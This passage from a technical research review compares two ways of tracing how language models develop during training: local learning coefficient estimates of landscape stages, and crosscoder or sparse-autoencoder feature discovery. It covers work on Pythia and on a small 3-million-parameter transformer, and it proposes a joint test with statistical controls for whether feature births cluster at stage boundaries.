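$A$ and $B$ limit how much the removed modes affect the model's gradients and average log-probabilities, $Q$ limits the slope of the loss, and $M$ limits its curvature. With $n\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 300$, $Q = 10$, $M = 20$ and $A = B = 0.01$, the bound is 0.3. At these settings, the proof works only if $M$ is below 30. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of $M$ for large transformers, and the one they cite for a small image classifier is 150, so the conditions may not hold in practice.

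If the result carries over, the LLC misses many of the features a crosscoder is meant to find. When one token always follows another and appears nowhere else, the strength of that mode is the square root of the pair's frequency, so a pair with a frequency of one in a million has a strength of 0.001. A model could form a feature for a rare legal phrase without visibly changing the LLC. Raising $\beta$ makes the estimate sensitive to weaker modes.

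The theory may also explain why estimates made away from a minimum work at all. While a model is still improving, a checkpoint may be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns the model has already learned, even though it is not at a minimum of the full loss.

### The two timelines side by side

Researchers can use the LLC to detect when a model reorganizes without having to choose a dictionary, but they then have to find out what changed. A crosscoder identifies candidate changes, but only in properties it has latents for. No one has published both analyses for the same training run, so the table compares the small model's stages with the Pythia dates from earlier sections.

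| Development | 3-million-parameter model (steps) | Pythia (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram statistics | 0–900 | Before about 1,000 |
| Common multigrams | 900–6,500 | No crosscoder date |
| Previous-token mechanism | Heads: 6,500–8,500 | Latents: 1,000–5,000 |
| Induction | Heads: 8,500–17,000 | Heads: by 1,000; latents: mostly 10,000–100,000 |
| Late training | 17,000–50,000, unexplained | Many latents still growing or declining |

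The order is the same, and the first row fits the statistical phase that Ge and colleagues describe. But the agreement is weak evidence that the two methods detect the same events. Bigrams require only the current token, and induction requires previous-token information, so almost any method should find this order. The step numbers aren't comparable, because the models differ in size, architecture, vocabulary and training schedule.

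The two timelines differ more in shape than in order. Most emergent latents in Pythia begin to grow in one wave around step 1,000, while the small model's coefficient has four plateaus spread over the first third of the run. If every landscape stage brought its own set of features, a crosscoder fitted to the small model should show several waves. Pythia's coefficient may also have fewer plateaus, or Pythia's public checkpoints may be too far apart to separate the waves.

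### Comparisons between the two kinds of method

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, made the most direct comparison so far. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in the final Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. The clusters often depend on context, so an asterisk used for multiplication falls into a different cluster from one used for italics. Different words can also share a cluster, as "will", "must" and "should" do. The team searched for matching latents in public SAEs for Pythia-70M, counting a latent as a match if it was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. They found matches for 259 clusters (50.8%).

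That overlap is hard to interpret. The clusters and latents come from different models, which could make it too low. Gordon and colleagues also point out that each token belongs to only one cluster, while several latents can fire on it, so we shouldn't expect a perfect match. But some matches may be trivial. Seven of their twelve example clusters contain just one predicted token, such as an opening bracket in a function call. An SAE latent that fires on every opening bracket could match that cluster without distinguishing function calls from anything else, and SAEs find such latents even in untrained networks. Repeating the comparison on the step-0 checkpoint would show how much of the 50.8% comes from token identity. The figure also doesn't measure what share of SAE latents have a matching cluster.

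Both methods were applied to finished models, so the result gives no information about timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) measured timing with linear probes instead of a dictionary. Billa trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and estimated the LLC over training for the smallest model (405,000 parameters). The probes could often extract the correct answer from the last layer earlier in training than the model could produce it. The LLC changed at about the same time as the model's accuracy, so it was not an earlier signal.

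This suggests that features might form before the LLC changes. A crosscoder can detect a feature as soon as it appears in the activations, but the LLC depends on the loss, so a feature that later layers don't yet use should hardly affect it. Billa's evidence for this is weak because the study used very strong localization ($\gamma = 10{,}000$), which could have flattened any early change in the LLC curve.

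Billa also reports that the effective rank of the activations always reached its minimum before the model learned any of the hard tasks, and calls this a reliable precursor. But that order was close to guaranteed, because the minimum always came within roughly the first 1,000 steps and the hard tasks are the ones that took thousands of steps to learn.

### A joint test

Running both methods on one training run could settle whether landscape stages coincide with the first appearance of features, but no one appears to have published such a study. The small model would be easiest to start with, because its stages are known and fitting a crosscoder to it would take little compute. Pythia-6.9B is another option, since Ge and colleagues have fitted a crosscoder to it and researchers have already estimated its LLC.

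The first step is to estimate the coefficient at many checkpoints with fixed sampler settings, repeat the estimates with different noise, and write down the stage boundaries before fitting a dictionary. The coefficient curve could then be used to choose checkpoints for the crosscoder, in place of the plots of accuracy and activation similarity that Bayazit and colleagues used. But a crosscoder can date a feature's birth only to one of its checkpoints, so if most checkpoints are near stage boundaries, it will date most births there too. Checkpoints therefore need to be spaced as closely in the middle of each stage as they are near the boundaries.

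Counting feature births also requires a definition of birth, such as the step at which a latent's decoder norm reaches half its maximum. The count should treat latents that look like parts of one split feature as a single feature and exclude latents that don't reappear when the crosscoder is retrained with another seed.

The next step is to test whether births cluster near the boundaries. Suppose the checkpoints run from step 100 to step 50,000, and we count a birth as near a boundary if it is within about 12% of it (0.05 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Windows of this size around the small model's four boundaries cover 15% of the logarithmic range. If the crosscoder finds 1,000 births, we would expect about 150 in the windows if births were spread evenly over that range. If 260 are there instead, a standard test that treats the births as independent would give overwhelming evidence of clustering.

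The overlap could easily be chance, because feature births aren't independent. If 200 of the 260 births belong to a single wave, the result depends mostly on where that wave fell, and a randomly placed wave would land in one of the windows about 15% of the time. A shifted-time null accounts for this by moving all the births by the same random amount along the logarithmic time axis, with wraparound, and recounting how many fall in the windows. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often the observed overlap would arise if the births were clustered in the same waves but unrelated to the boundaries.

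Timing also matters because Hoogland and colleagues' stage boundaries are pauses. Features that form during a stage should start growing just after a boundary and reach half their size mid-stage, so births defined by half size might be rarer at the boundaries than elsewhere. If features form before the model uses them, the births would shift earlier. One could test a range of lags and, for a fair comparison, also take the best lag in each shifted version.

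Even a clear match wouldn't show that one kind of change causes the other, since the learning-rate schedule could cause both. Retraining with a longer warmup would test this. Reweighting the training data, as in *Patterning*, would be a more specific test. If reducing the number of repeated word pairs delayed both the induction latents and the boundary at step 8,500, but didn't move the boundary at step 900, the schedule would be an unlikely explanation.
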